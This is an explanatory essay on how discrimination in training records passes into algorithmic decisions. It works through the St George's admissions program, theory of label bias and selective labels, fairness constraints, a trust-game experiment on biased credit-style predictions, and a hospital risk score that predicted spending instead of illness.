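# Whether Bias in Training Data Carries Over into Learned Decisions and Lowers Social Welfare

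## How a decision rule learns discrimination, and how the loss is counted

Employers, lenders, courts, police forces, hospitals and welfare offices use software that learns from past records to decide, or advise on, whom to hire, lend to, release on bail, search, treat or investigate. This software applies a learned decision policy, which combines a prediction with a cut-off or ranking that turns it into a decision. The records often reflect discrimination by the people who made the earlier decisions. A recruiter may have preferred men, or a police force may have searched one neighbourhood more than another. The learned policy may reproduce that discrimination, weaken it, or reverse it by favouring the group that people used to treat badly. Any discrimination that carries over causes a loss, which depends on who loses, who gains, and what alternative the policy is compared with.

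The slogan "bias in, bias out" describes only the case in which a decision rule reproduces the discrimination in its training data unchanged. An admissions program from the 1970s fits this case almost perfectly.

### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to automate the first sift of applications, partly to save time and partly to evaluate every applicant the same way. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote a program to do the same. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the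 AI Incident Database, adds that he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

The panel's gradings penalised women and people from ethnic minorities, so a program that matched those gradings had to do the same. The national application form did not ask about race, but the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of 3 points for being a woman.

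Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, saw the effect on a screen in November 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recounts asking an administrator to enter the same applicant first as a Caucasian man and then as a non-Caucasian woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and the higher score meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes the scale as running the other way, with points taken off an applicant's score, but its deductions of 15 and 3 points add up to the 18-point difference Collier saw.

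Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. Earlier that year, the two men had published evidence of racial and sexual discrimination in selection at London's medical schools, according to *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* (City St George's). The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

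Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. IEEE Spectrum gives the same 60 but puts the yearly applicants at 2,500. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, writes that the bias could have denied an interview to up to 60 non-Caucasian candidates in one year, so the accounts differ on whether the 60 includes white women. At most, about 3 percent of applicants were affected. The share among minority applicants must have been higher, but nobody could calculate it because the forms did not record race.

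The school still had a larger share of minority students than most of its rivals. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at the Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that minority candidates earned the grades and entered through clearing, the late round that fills places after exam results come out. About 37 percent of non-Caucasian entrants came in that way, compared with 11 percent of Caucasian entrants. Counting the students therefore did not reveal the discrimination in the initial screening.

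The Commission concluded that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors," as quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025). The article notes that Franglen put the negative weights in by hand to make the results resemble the old decisions, whereas a modern system finds such correlations automatically. But if the aim is to match discriminatory grades, the weights that match best will be discriminatory, whether a person or a fitting procedure picks them. The hand-written weights did have the advantage that the Commission could read them, which gave it the kind of concrete evidence that a panel's private judgements would never have supplied.

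### Where the discrimination gets in

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) separates a predictive algorithm, which takes in past records and returns a prediction for each kind of person, from a decision rule, which uses the predictions to choose people. The records contain people's characteristics and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. At St George's, the data were old application forms, the label was the panel's grade, the prediction was the program's score, and the decision rule was the cut-off for an interview. The school presumably cared about who would make a good student or a good doctor, but the system included no measure of either.

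Bias enters most directly through a label that records past decisions. If the label is "the panel liked this person" or "the firm hired this person", an accurate model predicts the decision-maker's behaviour, including any prejudice. More data does not help, because it only makes the model reproduce that behaviour more exactly.

A label can also record a real outcome inaccurately. An employer wants productive workers but has only performance reviews. A court wants to know who will commit a crime but has only arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol. An error that is the same for everyone, such as reviews that are all one point too generous, doesn't change how people are ranked. Label bias occurs when the average gap between the label, *L*, and the outcome that matters, *Y*, differs between groups among people with the same recorded characteristics. If reviewers mark women half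 a point too low, a system that predicts the reviews perfectly will rank women below equally productive men.

Selective labels pose a different problem. Each recorded outcome may be correct, but outcomes are recorded only for people who received a certain decision. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a court learns who absconds only among the people a judge released. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that discrimination in this kind of selection need not carry over and can even reverse. Suppose a loan officer dislikes group B and lends to its members only when something in the interview, never recorded in the file, is unusually reassuring. The B borrowers in the records are then a carefully selected group, and they repay well. A model trained only on the files associates group B with good repayment and scores future B applicants too high. This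 reversal is assured only if labels are selective, the decision-maker acts on dislike, and the decision-maker saw information that the data lack.

*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the profits of a firm that uses a score with reversed bias and a firm that uses a score with the original prejudice. In its model, the reversed score is more profitable when the people who generated the data were only mildly prejudiced. Past a certain level of prejudice, the firm earns more with the score that marks the disadvantaged group down. This result is theoretical and does not establish which case applies to real firms, but it does mean that a profit-seeking firm cannot be relied on to prefer the score that helps the disadvantaged group.

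Even a perfectly random sample will contain few records from a minority group, so predictions about its members will be noisier. These errors have no fixed direction, but they make the group's strong candidates harder to identify. Rambachan and colleagues consider this tolerable because a planner can still do no better than use the best available estimate. Their results assume a random sample of the population, so they set discriminatory selection aside.

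Proxies are characteristics that stand in for group membership. Surname and place of birth did this at St George's, where the form had no box for race. Past income and credit history do it less openly, since discrimination in jobs and lending has already shaped both. A proxy carries the bias in a label over to people whose group the system has never recorded, so deleting the race column achieves little. The proxy does not create bias by itself, because if the label is sound, a model will use a surname only as far as it helps predict the real outcome.

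Whether this produces inheritance or reversal depends a good deal on why the earlier decision-makers discriminated. Economists distinguish two motives. Taste-based discrimination, which Rambachan and colleagues trace to Gary Becker's 1957 work, means treating a group worse than predicted outcomes would justify, out of dislike or at some private cost. In their model, a discriminating employer multiplies each disadvantaged applicant's expected output by some number below one before ranking all applicants. Statistical discrimination means judging individuals by beliefs about their group because one knows too little about them personally. An employer who dislikes no one but thinks graduates of one type of school are weaker on average discriminates statistically.

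The loss depends on the employer's motive. An employer who acts on taste passes over people he expects to be better, and so loses output. One who discriminates statistically on correct beliefs loses none, given what he knows, though able members of the group still lose out because they are judged by its average. If his beliefs are wrong, he loses output too. False beliefs look very much like dislike to an outside observer. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the theory, reports an argument by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg that the traditional tests for taste may fail to separate the two when the data come from a single period. Training sets are usually data of this kind, and they record past decisions without the motives behind them.

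### Counting the loss

Efficiency is the total amount of the desired outcome that the decisions produce, whoever receives it: loans repaid, productive hires, patients who recover. Social welfare adds weights. Rambachan and colleagues define it, with the notation slightly changed, as

Welfare = Σ ψ(g) · θ(g, x) · t(g, x) · P(g, x)

where the sum runs over every combination of group *g* and characteristics *x*. P(g, x) is the share of the population with that combination, t(g, x) is the probability that the policy selects such a person, and θ(g, x) is the average true outcome among them. The weight ψ(g) states how much society values an outcome in group *g*. With equal weights, welfare and efficiency coincide. A heavier weight on a disadvantaged group expresses a preference for equity, and a later section takes up what such weights imply for regulation.

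The formula uses the true outcome θ, not the label, so a policy may score very well against its own records and badly by this measure. The formula sums only over the people the policy selects, but it can still account for those it rejects. Rambachan and colleagues define the outcome as the difference that selection makes to a person's well-being, so the loss to someone rejected is the gain they would have had. This still requires agreement about which outcome matters. In bail decisions, for example, people may disagree about whether offences by released defendants are the only thing that should count.

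Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, competing for 100 places. In both groups, half the applicants are strong, with a 0.8 chance of success, and the other half are weaker, with a 0.4 chance. A rule that ranks everyone by their true chances takes the 50 strong applicants from each group, and on average 80 of the 100 succeed.

Suppose the records understate the score of every member of B by 0.3. The strong B applicants now score 0.5 and the weaker ones 0.1. This bias appears unjust, but it causes no loss because the strong B applicants still rank above the weaker A applicants, who score 0.4. The same 100 people get in and the same 80 succeed.

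If the penalty rises to 0.5, the scores of strong B applicants fall to 0.3, below those of every A applicant. All 100 places then go to group A. The 50 strong and 50 weaker applicants admitted produce 40 + 20 = 60 successes. Group B loses 40 successes and group A gains 20, so the total falls by 20.

The jump comes when the penalty exceeds 0.4, the difference between a strong applicant and a weaker one. Harm therefore depends on whether the bias changes who is selected, rather than growing smoothly with the amount of bias. So the decision rule matters as much as the prediction, which the table below shows by varying the rule.

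| Decision rule | Penalty on B | Selected, A / B | Successes, A / B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 100 | none | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 80 |
| Best 100 | 0.3 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 80 |
| Best 100 | 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 60 |
| Best 60, ties broken at random | none | 30 / 30 | 24 / 24 | 48 |
| Best 60, ties broken at random | 0.3 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 8 | 48 |
| Everyone scoring 0.6 or more | none | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 80 |
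| Everyone scoring 0.6 or more | 0.3 | 50 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 40 |

With 60 places, the penalty of 0.3 does not change efficiency, but B's average successes fall from 24 to 8. The penalty changes only how successes are divided between the groups, so its effect does not show up in total output. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, the same penalty excludes every member of B, and A gains nothing.

The size of the loss depends on the weight given to each group's successes. When B is marked down by 0.5, welfare falls by 40 times B's weight and rises by 20 times A's. If both weights are 1, the net loss is 20. If B's weight is doubled, the net loss is 60. The biased rule would raise welfare only if a success in A were valued at more than twice a success in B.

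The size of these losses depends on what the system is compared with. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that it makes a difference whether one compares an algorithm with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with decisions in an ideal world. Three benchmarks are useful: the human decision-makers whom the system replaces or advises, the same system without the bias, and the best policy possible with the available information. Suppose the human selectors had marked B down by 0.5, just as the rule does. The system would then lose no successes relative to them, but 20 relative to the unbiased version of itself. If it had learned only 0.3 of the humans' 0.5 markdown, it would still be biased but would produce 20 more successes than the people it replaced. In this toy case the unbiased rule is also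 the best possible one, but in practice it usually is not, since a system can be free of group bias and still predict poorly.

The loss at St George's depends on the benchmark. The program changed little compared with the selectors, as the close match with their gradings implies. Up to 60 people a year missed interviews that the same program would have given them without the penalties. Nobody can compare the program with the best possible selection, because the school had no record of how the people it turned away would have done.

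### Fairness constraints and repairs

Much of the computer science literature uses fairness constraints, which are conditions that the policy must satisfy across groups, instead of weighing outcomes. Three such constraints are common.

Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, require the policy to select the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to make mistakes about each group equally often. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, set out two versions from Hardt and colleagues. Under *equal opportunity*, people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. *Equalized odds* adds the same requirement for people who would fail. Calibration is a condition on the prediction. For example, about 70 percent of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 should succeed.

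The unbiased rule in the example satisfies all three criteria, since the groups are identical. Subtracting 0.3 from B applicants' scores breaks calibration, because B applicants who score 0.5 then succeed 80 percent of the time. With 100 places, though, selection rates and error rates stay equal, so an auditor who checked only who got in would pass the biased rule.

When groups have different overall rates of success, known as base rates, calibration and equal error rates usually cannot both hold. If B in the example instead has 30 strong applicants and 70 weaker ones, and there are 80 places, a rule using accurate, calibrated scores selects all 80 strong applicants. In A, 60 people would succeed if selected, and the rule picks 40 of them, or 67 percent. In B, 52 would succeed, and the rule picks 24, or 46 percent. The rule also selects 25 percent of those in A who would fail, against 12.5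 percent in B. These gaps arise without anyone's score being marked down, because calibrated scores put more of the higher-rate group above any given cut-off, both those who would succeed and those who would fail. To equalise the errors, one must either inflate B's scores, which ends calibration, or give B a lower cut-off, after which selected members of B succeed less often than selected members of A. Perfect prediction would avoid the conflict. Rambachan and colleagues treat the incompatibility as well known, and take it as one reason to begin from outcomes and weights instead.

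Constraints can also reduce the total number of successes. In the same altered example, the unconstrained choice yields 64 successes, 40 in A and 24 in B. Equal selection rates would give each group 40 places. A would then have 32 successes and B would have 28, including 4 from the ten weaker applicants who now get in. The total would fall to 60 because A loses 8 successes and B gains 4. This is an improvement only if one values a success in B at more than twice a success in A, and the constraint does not specify how to weigh them.

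Selective labels also make error rates hard to check, because a developer can measure them only among people whose outcomes are on record. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the New York police's stop-and-frisk records to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that, within those records, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated what the same rule would do across the city's population by reweighting the records to match the racial make-up of each police precinct. It would target 11 percent of innocent white people, but 14 percent of innocent Black people, 15 percent of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that within a precinct and racial group the people stopped resemble those not stopped, which is a strong assumption about police stops. Still, the direction of the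 result matches what their theory predicts when one group has had less benefit of the doubt in the past.

Kallus and Zhou's result conflicts less than it appears to with Rambachan and Roth's finding that biased selection can end up favouring the group that suffered it. In Kallus and Zhou's leading case, the earlier decision-makers acted on characteristics that are in the data. The predictions are then sound, but the adjustment goes wrong because the developer tuned it to an unrepresentative set of people. Rambachan and Roth's reversal occurs when the decision-makers saw information that is missing from the data, which makes the predictions themselves inaccurate. Telling which case applies requires knowing how the old decisions were made.

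Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the final decisions to reduce differences in treatment between groups. Before training, a developer can give some records more weight, change some labels, or select or transform characteristics (*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, 2025). *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the aim as weakening the correlation between group membership and the rest of the data. During training, the developer can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the model minimises, or train a second, adversarial model to guess a person's group from the first model's output, so that the first learns to produce output that reveals less about group membership. After training, the developer can leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores or cut-offs, for instance by setting a different threshold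 for each group.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the practical merits of making changes to the data, during training, and after training. Changes to the data work with any type of model, but often there is no guarantee of how much accuracy will be lost. Changes during training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and the chosen fairness measure. Changes after training avoid expensive retraining.

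In the original example, with B marked down by 0.5, any of the three corrections could restore the 80 successes: correcting B's labels, training under a requirement of equal selection rates, or adding 0.5 to B's scores at the end. Correcting the labels or the scores requires knowing the size of the error, which biased records do not contain. Requiring equal selection rates does not depend on this knowledge. It gives exactly the right answer here because the two groups really are alike, but in the altered example, where they are not, it reduced the number of successes by four.

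## A trust game in which the training data were biased by degrees

Nobody could say how the applicants St George's rejected would have done. In an experimental game, researchers can learn what would have happened by asking players in advance what they would do in each situation. Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues, in *The Terminator of Social Welfare*, a 2020 working paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Frankfurt, used such answers to measure welfare directly while making a prediction model increasingly biased against women.

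### The game

The game is a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Two strangers each start with 10 units of money. The first mover either keeps the 10 units (defects) or sends them to the second mover (cooperates). The second mover sees this choice and decides whether to keep or send. Any money sent doubles on the way.

If both send, each ends with 20, for a total of 40. If the first mover sends and the second keeps, the first has nothing and the second has 30. If both keep, each still has 10, for a total of 20.

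A bank considering a loan faces a similar problem, because it gains by trusting people who will repay but has to guess who they are. The game has selective labels too, because a first mover who keeps the money never finds out what the partner would have done.

Bauer and colleagues closed this gap by asking every participant for two answers as second mover, one in case the first mover sent the money and one in case the first mover kept it. They also recorded what each participant would do as first mover. With these three answers, they could pair any two participants, replace the human first mover with a program, and determine what would have happened.

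The participants were first-semester economics students at a large German university, who answered online between 2016 and 2019. The researchers paid a random 5 percent of them according to their choices, at one euro per unit. Of the 3,624 responses, many of them fragmentary, 1,051 remained after cleaning. The researchers kept only students who, as second movers, either reciprocated or always defected, who made up 93 percent of the usable responses. About 75 percent of the women and 69 percent of the men reciprocated.

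### How the bias got in

For each run, Bauer and colleagues set aside a quarter of the students as the population playing the game. They trained a model on the rest to predict whether a second mover would reciprocate, using 16 questionnaire items such as personality scores, attitude to risk and gender. The model was a boosted random forest, which combines many small decision trees and gives extra weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong.

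If a second mover reciprocates with probability *p*, the first mover gets 20*p* on average by sending the money and 10 by keeping it. The system therefore sent the money whenever it predicted that *p* was at least 0.5.

The researchers introduced bias by choosing which records to include in the training data. In the least biased version, half of the women and half of the men were reciprocators. The researchers then lowered the share among women to zero in steps of five percentage points, keeping the share among men and the total number of records fixed.

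The average prediction for women in the playing population fell from 0.69 in the least biased version to 0.50 when a quarter of the women in the training data were reciprocators, and to 0.03 when none were. The true rate was 0.75 in every version. The average prediction for men stayed between 0.58 and 0.63.

### What the bias cost

Welfare here is the sum of the two players' payoffs, with equal weights. Over 64,000 simulated games for each version, it averaged 28.7 when humans moved first, 31.8 with the least biased system and 25.3 with the most biased one. These averages can be rebuilt from how often each outcome occurred. For the human first movers:

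0.364 × 40 + 0.144 × 30 + 0.492 × 20 = 28.7

The same sum works for both systems.

| First mover | Both cooperate | First mover exploited | Both defect | Welfare | First mover's payoff | Second mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 36.4% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 28.7 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| Least biased system | 49.3% | 19.2% | 31.5% | 31.8 | 13.0 | 18.8 |
| Most biased system | 21.8% | 9.1% | 69.1% | 25.3 | 11.3 | 14.0 |

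Human first movers lost most by being too cautious. When they kept their money, the second mover would have reciprocated 71.6 percent of the time. The least biased system chose differently from the human in about half of all games. Its choice was better for the first mover in 29 of every 100 games and worse in 21.

Between the two extremes, the system's advantage over the humans shrank gradually and then became a loss. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the harm appeared all at once because everyone of the same type had the same score. Here the women's scores were widely spread, so each cut in the share of reciprocators among women in the training data pushed more of the scores below 0.5. The system did about as well as the humans when that share was 20 percent, and worse below that. At 25 percent it still made better choices than the humans even though its average prediction for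 women was 0.25 too low, so a system can be badly biased and still outperform the people it replaces.

Women bore most of the loss. The most biased system cooperated with 1.5 percent of the women who would have reciprocated, compared with 60.3 percent of the men who would have. As second movers, women received 37.8 percent less than they did from human first movers. First movers also lost, by 20 percent when their partner was a woman and by 7 percent across all games.

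Male second movers did 4 or 6 percent better with the most biased system than with humans (the paper gives both figures). But they did 10.2 percent better with the least biased system, so the bias against women reduced men's gains too. Bauer and colleagues suggest that removing reciprocating women left the training data as a whole less balanced, which would explain why the predictions for men also fell slightly.

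The first mover loses from the bias, so anyone who uses such a system has a selfish reason to want it corrected. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* reaches a less reassuring result, but in its model the firm has only two scores, both distorted. The selfish reason matters only if the user can see the loss.

### Why precision did not reveal the harm

A lender or employer can check how often the people it accepted turned out well, a measure called precision. In the game, precision is the share of the system's cooperative moves that second movers reciprocated. It was 0.72 for the least biased system, 0.71 for the most biased, and near 0.71 at every level in between.

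Recall, the share of all reciprocators with whom the system cooperated, fell from 0.69 to 0.30. But calculating recall requires knowing what the rejected people would have done, which Bauer and colleagues knew and a bank does not. Precision would also not have revealed the harm in the example with groups A and B, because 80 percent of those selected under the fixed cut-off succeeded with or without the penalty.

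Testing the model on held-out records would have been even more misleading. On test data drawn from the same distorted records, the most biased model was right 84 percent of the time and the least biased 75 percent. If the records contain no reciprocating women, a model that expects every woman to defect will be right about every woman in the test data.

Bauer and colleagues do not discuss another reason why precision barely moved. About 71.6 percent of all second movers reciprocated, so a system that picked its partners at random would also have had a precision of about 0.72.

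### How good was the "unbiased" system?

Bauer and colleagues call the version trained on equal numbers of reciprocating and non-reciprocating women unbiased, and they treat it as a measure of what such a system can achieve. The calculations below, which use their figures but are not in their paper, suggest that this benchmark is low.

The system cooperated in 68.5 percent of games. Of the partners it cooperated with, 72.0 percent reciprocated, and 70.9 percent of those it refused would have done so, so its predictions hardly separated partners who would reciprocate from those who would not. Cooperating at random at the same rate would have produced the same welfare (31.8) and first-mover payoff (13.0), to one decimal place. The system did better than the humans, who cooperated in 50.8 percent of games, because it cooperated more often, though it was hardly any better at telling whom to trust.

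Cooperating with everyone would have done better than either. Welfare would have been

0.716 × 40 + 0.284 × 30 = 37.2

and the first mover would have received 0.716 × 20 = 14.3 on average. The paper's own theory recommends this rule to a first mover who knows only the average, because it says to cooperate whenever at least half of second movers reciprocate.

Balancing the sample probably explains much of the shortfall. Developers often train on equal numbers of each outcome so that the model learns to predict the rarer one too. But a model trained this way starts from a reciprocation rate of 50 percent, when the real rate was about 72. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.716/0.284, or about 2.5, corrects for this by Bayes' rule. A prediction of 0.5 then becomes 0.716, and the right cut-off for the uncorrected predictions is about 0.28, but Bauer and colleagues left it at 0.5.

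The resulting predictions were too low by about 0.06 for women and 0.07 for men, and the difference between these errors was not significant. But because the cut-off was fixed, the low predictions still excluded reciprocators of both sexes. A check for group bias would not have caught this problem.

The balancing may also have inflated the test scores. The least biased model correctly classified 77 percent of the non-reciprocators in the test data but avoided only about a third of them in the simulated games. A gap like this would arise if the balancing copied non-reciprocators' records to even out the numbers, and copies of the same student's record ended up in both the training and the test data. The paper describes the balancing too briefly to tell whether this happened.

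The welfare loss from the most biased system depends heavily on the benchmark. The system produced 3.4 units less welfare per game than the human players, 6.5 less than the least biased system and 11.9 less than cooperating with everyone.

The last of these figures also reflects a peculiarity of the game, which is that cooperation always raises total welfare, even when the second mover is certain to keep the money. An exploited first mover loses 10 units but the second mover gains 20, so the total rises from 20 to 30. Predictions therefore help the first mover but cannot raise total welfare above what trusting everybody achieves. A first mover who knew everyone's type and cooperated only with reciprocators would receive 17.2, but total welfare would be 34.3, compared with 37.2 from trusting everybody.

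Real loans and jobs often differ from this game because a failed loan or a bad hire can destroy value. Bauer and colleagues partly allow for this by leaving out the games in which the system was exploited and the human would have defected, which lowers the least biased system's welfare gain over humans from 10.7 to 6.9 percent. A December 2020 revision, *The Economic Consequences of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues, 2020), replaced the human benchmark with an ideal world in which nobody lacks information about anyone else. It again found that welfare falls as discrimination rises.

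### What retraining repaired

Bauer and colleagues also let the system learn from its own decisions. After each round of games, they added the second movers it had cooperated with, and their responses, to the training data and retrained the model. They repeated this for 100 rounds.

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what the person did, counted as 1 or 0. For the most biased system, it fell from 0.52 to 0.26 after 25 rounds and to 0.10 after 50. Over those 50 rounds, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.17 for women and from 0.37 to 0.04 for men. The system that started with 20 percent reciprocators among the women recovered completely, in that its error reached 0.04 for both sexes.

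The most biased system at first cooperated with only about 1 percent of women. But three-quarters of women reciprocated, so the few records it gathered were mostly favourable. These raised its predictions of how likely other women were to reciprocate, so it cooperated with more of them and gathered data faster. A system that refused every woman would have collected no records on them, which is one argument for deliberate exploration. Feedback can also reinforce bias, as it may when police return to the places where they made earlier arrests.

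Theoretical work gives further reason not to count on self-correction. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model with one adjustable number accepts only applicants who turn out well. Retraining on the accepted applicants pushes that number to the highest value allowed, because the data never include a case that would count against it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over time. Their method estimates how far errors in the predicted labels distort the measured fairness. In partly synthetic tests, its results came close to those of a system with access to every outcome.

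A more basic weakness of the retraining result is that the same students played repeatedly. Each playing population had 256 students, and 64 of them acted as second movers in each round, so after 50 rounds the average student had been a second mover 12 or 13 times. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the model will probably overfit, but regard this as secondary to their purpose.

Predicting 0.716 for everyone would give an error of 0.20. The original model could barely tell reciprocators from the rest, so the retrained model's error of 0.04 very likely means that it had memorised individual students. Some of the improvement for women may well carry over to women who were not in the training data, but the experiment does not measure how much.

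In SAFE's *Poorly trained AI harms certain consumer groups*, Bauer applies the findings to credit and suggests that feedback with representative, unbiased data could greatly reduce or even solve the problem. A lender that learns only from the borrowers it accepts does not have such data.

*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2024), by three of the original researchers and a new colleague, again found in simulations that continuous updating can reduce discrimination and raise efficiency. But when people could override the model's predictions, their decisions could block the correction and even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory over time. When a user keeps refusing women, the next round of training data lacks those women's outcomes. SAFE's project page, *Algorithmic Discrimination*, therefore recommends that firms combine continued learning with safeguards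 against users who keep discriminating.

### From the game to real decisions

The experiment measures how much harm a given bias does once it is in the model. The researchers created the bias by removing women who reciprocated from the training data, so the experiment does not test whether past discrimination would produce it. A prejudiced lender's records might well show the opposite pattern, as in the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. The game's training data are more like what would result if women's successes were lost or never recorded.

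The human benchmark is also unusual because the students who moved first knew nothing about their partners, not even their sex, and so could not discriminate. Bauer and colleagues assume that seeing the 16 traits would not have changed the average human decision much. Real selectors do see such traits, and while some use them well, others, like the panel at St George's, use them to mark people down. A biased system would compare more favourably with a prejudiced panel than it did with these students.

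Economics students at one university may also be more or less trustworthy than borrowers or job applicants. The second movers' trustworthiness affects how much the system's low predictions cost the first mover. If fewer than half of second movers reciprocate, a first mover who trusts everyone earns less than one who trusts nobody.

No independent team appears to have repeated the welfare measurements. These measurements assume that second movers respond to a machine's decision as they would to a person's, because the students had answered with a human first mover in mind. Other experiments bear on this assumption.

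Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had participants play several games either with another person or with ChatGPT deciding for that person, who still received the payoff. In a trust game, second movers returned about 8 percent less when ChatGPT had made the first move. Payoffs across the games showed no such drop when participants did not know whether they faced a person or the model.

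As a rough illustration, suppose the share of reciprocators in Bauer and colleagues' game also fell by 8 percent, from 71.6 to about 66 percent. The least biased system would then earn the first mover about 12.2, no more than human first movers earned. Total welfare would fall only to about 31.4, because cooperation adds to the total even when the second mover exploits it.

The size of this effect probably depends on where the players live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with a similar number in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not artificial agents. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

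## A health programme that predicted spending instead of illness

The training data in the trust game were biased because the researchers removed records. Complete and correct records can also produce a biased policy if they measure something other than what the decision is about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in a commercial risk score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care.

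The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply this type of score to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the hospital in the study, the algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The algorithm did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

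Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most, but identifying them requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the neediest patients benefit most, so they only have to predict need. Need has no single measure, but insurers already record every patient's costs, and sicker people usually cost more. The developer therefore trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

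### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its label and its scores, along with the patients' later costs and medical records. Outside researchers rarely get all this information for a commercial system.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

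The score nevertheless predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who tested the score's calibration against spending, the recorded label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those who automatically qualified, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the white rate. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. A rule requiring equal selection rates would have made the bias worse by cutting Black patients' share of those who qualified to about 12 percent.

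Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe the same danger in lung cancer screening. In their data, 74 percent of Black people and 62 percent of white people exceed the recommended risk threshold of 2 percent. To screen 62 percent of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6 percent and turn away some who could expect to benefit.

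### How an accurate forecast of cost becomes a biased forecast of health

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

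Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons. Even insured patients may lack transport, time off work or child care. Doctors may discriminate, and patients may distrust them. In an Oakland trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Any of these reasons would affect the score in the same way.

Let c(g, h) be average spending on a patient in group *g* with *h* chronic conditions. Spending rises with illness, and at every level of illness c(Black, h) is lower than c(white, h). So if a Black patient and a white patient are both correctly predicted to cost $12,000, the Black patient is usually sicker.

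Suppose three patients compete for two places. The figures are invented, and each patient's spending stays the same from one year to the next.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Last year's spending, and next year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (white) | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| B (Black) | 4 | $2,200 | $8,800 |
| C (white) | 3 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

A and B are equally sick, but B saw fewer specialists and so had lower bills. An algorithm that predicts all three patients' costs perfectly gives the places to A and C, although C is healthier than B. B would have needed a fifth condition to qualify. This happens even without race as an input, because the bills already differ.

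This is bias inheritance because the less the health system spent on Black patients in the past, the lower they rank for extra care. Insurers record costs for every member, whether or not the member got into the programme, so this case doesn't have the selective labels that can reverse bias in lending.

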